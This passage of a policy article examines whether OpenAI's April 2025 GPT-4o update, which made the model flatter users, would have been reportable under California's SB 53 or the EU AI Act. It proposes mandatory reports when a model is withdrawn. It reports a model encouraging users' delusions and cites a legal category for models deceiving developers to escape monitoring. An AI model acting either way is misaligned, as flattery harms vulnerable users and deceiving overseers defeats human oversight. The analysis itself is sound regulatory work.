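In aviation, by contrast, federal law prevents parties in a damages suit from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence, though they can still prove the underlying facts. This lets the board explain a crash frankly without deciding who pays for it. A similar rule for AI could protect an independent investigator's conclusions while leaving the company's own messages and test results open to the courts. Protecting a postmortem that the company wrote alone would make less sense, because the company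 could then choose its facts and also keep a jury from hearing them.

### Whether OpenAI would have had to report the update

No AI incident-reporting law applied to OpenAI's April 25 update when it launched. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o took effect in August 2025. California adopted its own law in September 2025. Even if in force, neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report this episode.

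California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4o reached that level. Even if it did, the law requires reports only of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
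- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The update involved no theft or tampering, and the model flattered users but did not try to escape OpenAI's monitoring. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Encouraging people to trust their delusions fits none of these categories, regardless of how many people it hurts.

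Loss of control is the only category open to much argument. A plaintiff might say that OpenAI had lost control of the model because it behaved so differently from OpenAI's Model Spec. That would be a very broad reading of the phrase, since the company could withdraw the model whenever it chose and did so in about a day.

The European rules fit the episode better because they define reportable incidents by the harm caused. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including those that indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, describes how to comply and counts mental as well as physical harm. Flattery by a model is not a serious incident by itself, but it could be one if it contributed to a user's psychotic episode and weeks in hospital.

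| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Would the update have required a report? | Almost certainly not | Only if OpenAI knew or suspected that it had led to serious harm |
| Who would have received it? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 10 days after learning of the model's role in a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
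| Would the public have seen it? | No, apart from anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027 | Not automatically |

The European reporting duty depends heavily on what a company knows. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress in April 2025, so it might have had nothing to report even if the update had seriously harmed someone. The code partly addresses this by telling developers to look for incidents in outside sources, including news reports and social media. The April screenshots would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate, but most of them showed alarming answers rather than known injuries.

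A report to the AI Office would have had an advantage over the postmortem because the code calls for a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the harm and any failures of safeguards, and officials can ask follow-up questions. But readers outside government would probably have learned less from either system than from OpenAI's voluntary post. In Europe, developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

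Legislators could cover episodes like this one by requiring a report whenever a developer withdraws a widely used model because of its behavior. A company can't overlook its own rollback, and officials would not have to wait for proof that someone had been hurt. The report could include a short public section with the number of people exposed, the relevant test scores and any warnings raised before launch. A company might delay a rollback to avoid having to report it, so the duty would also have to apply when a company finds a serious fault and leaves the model in place.
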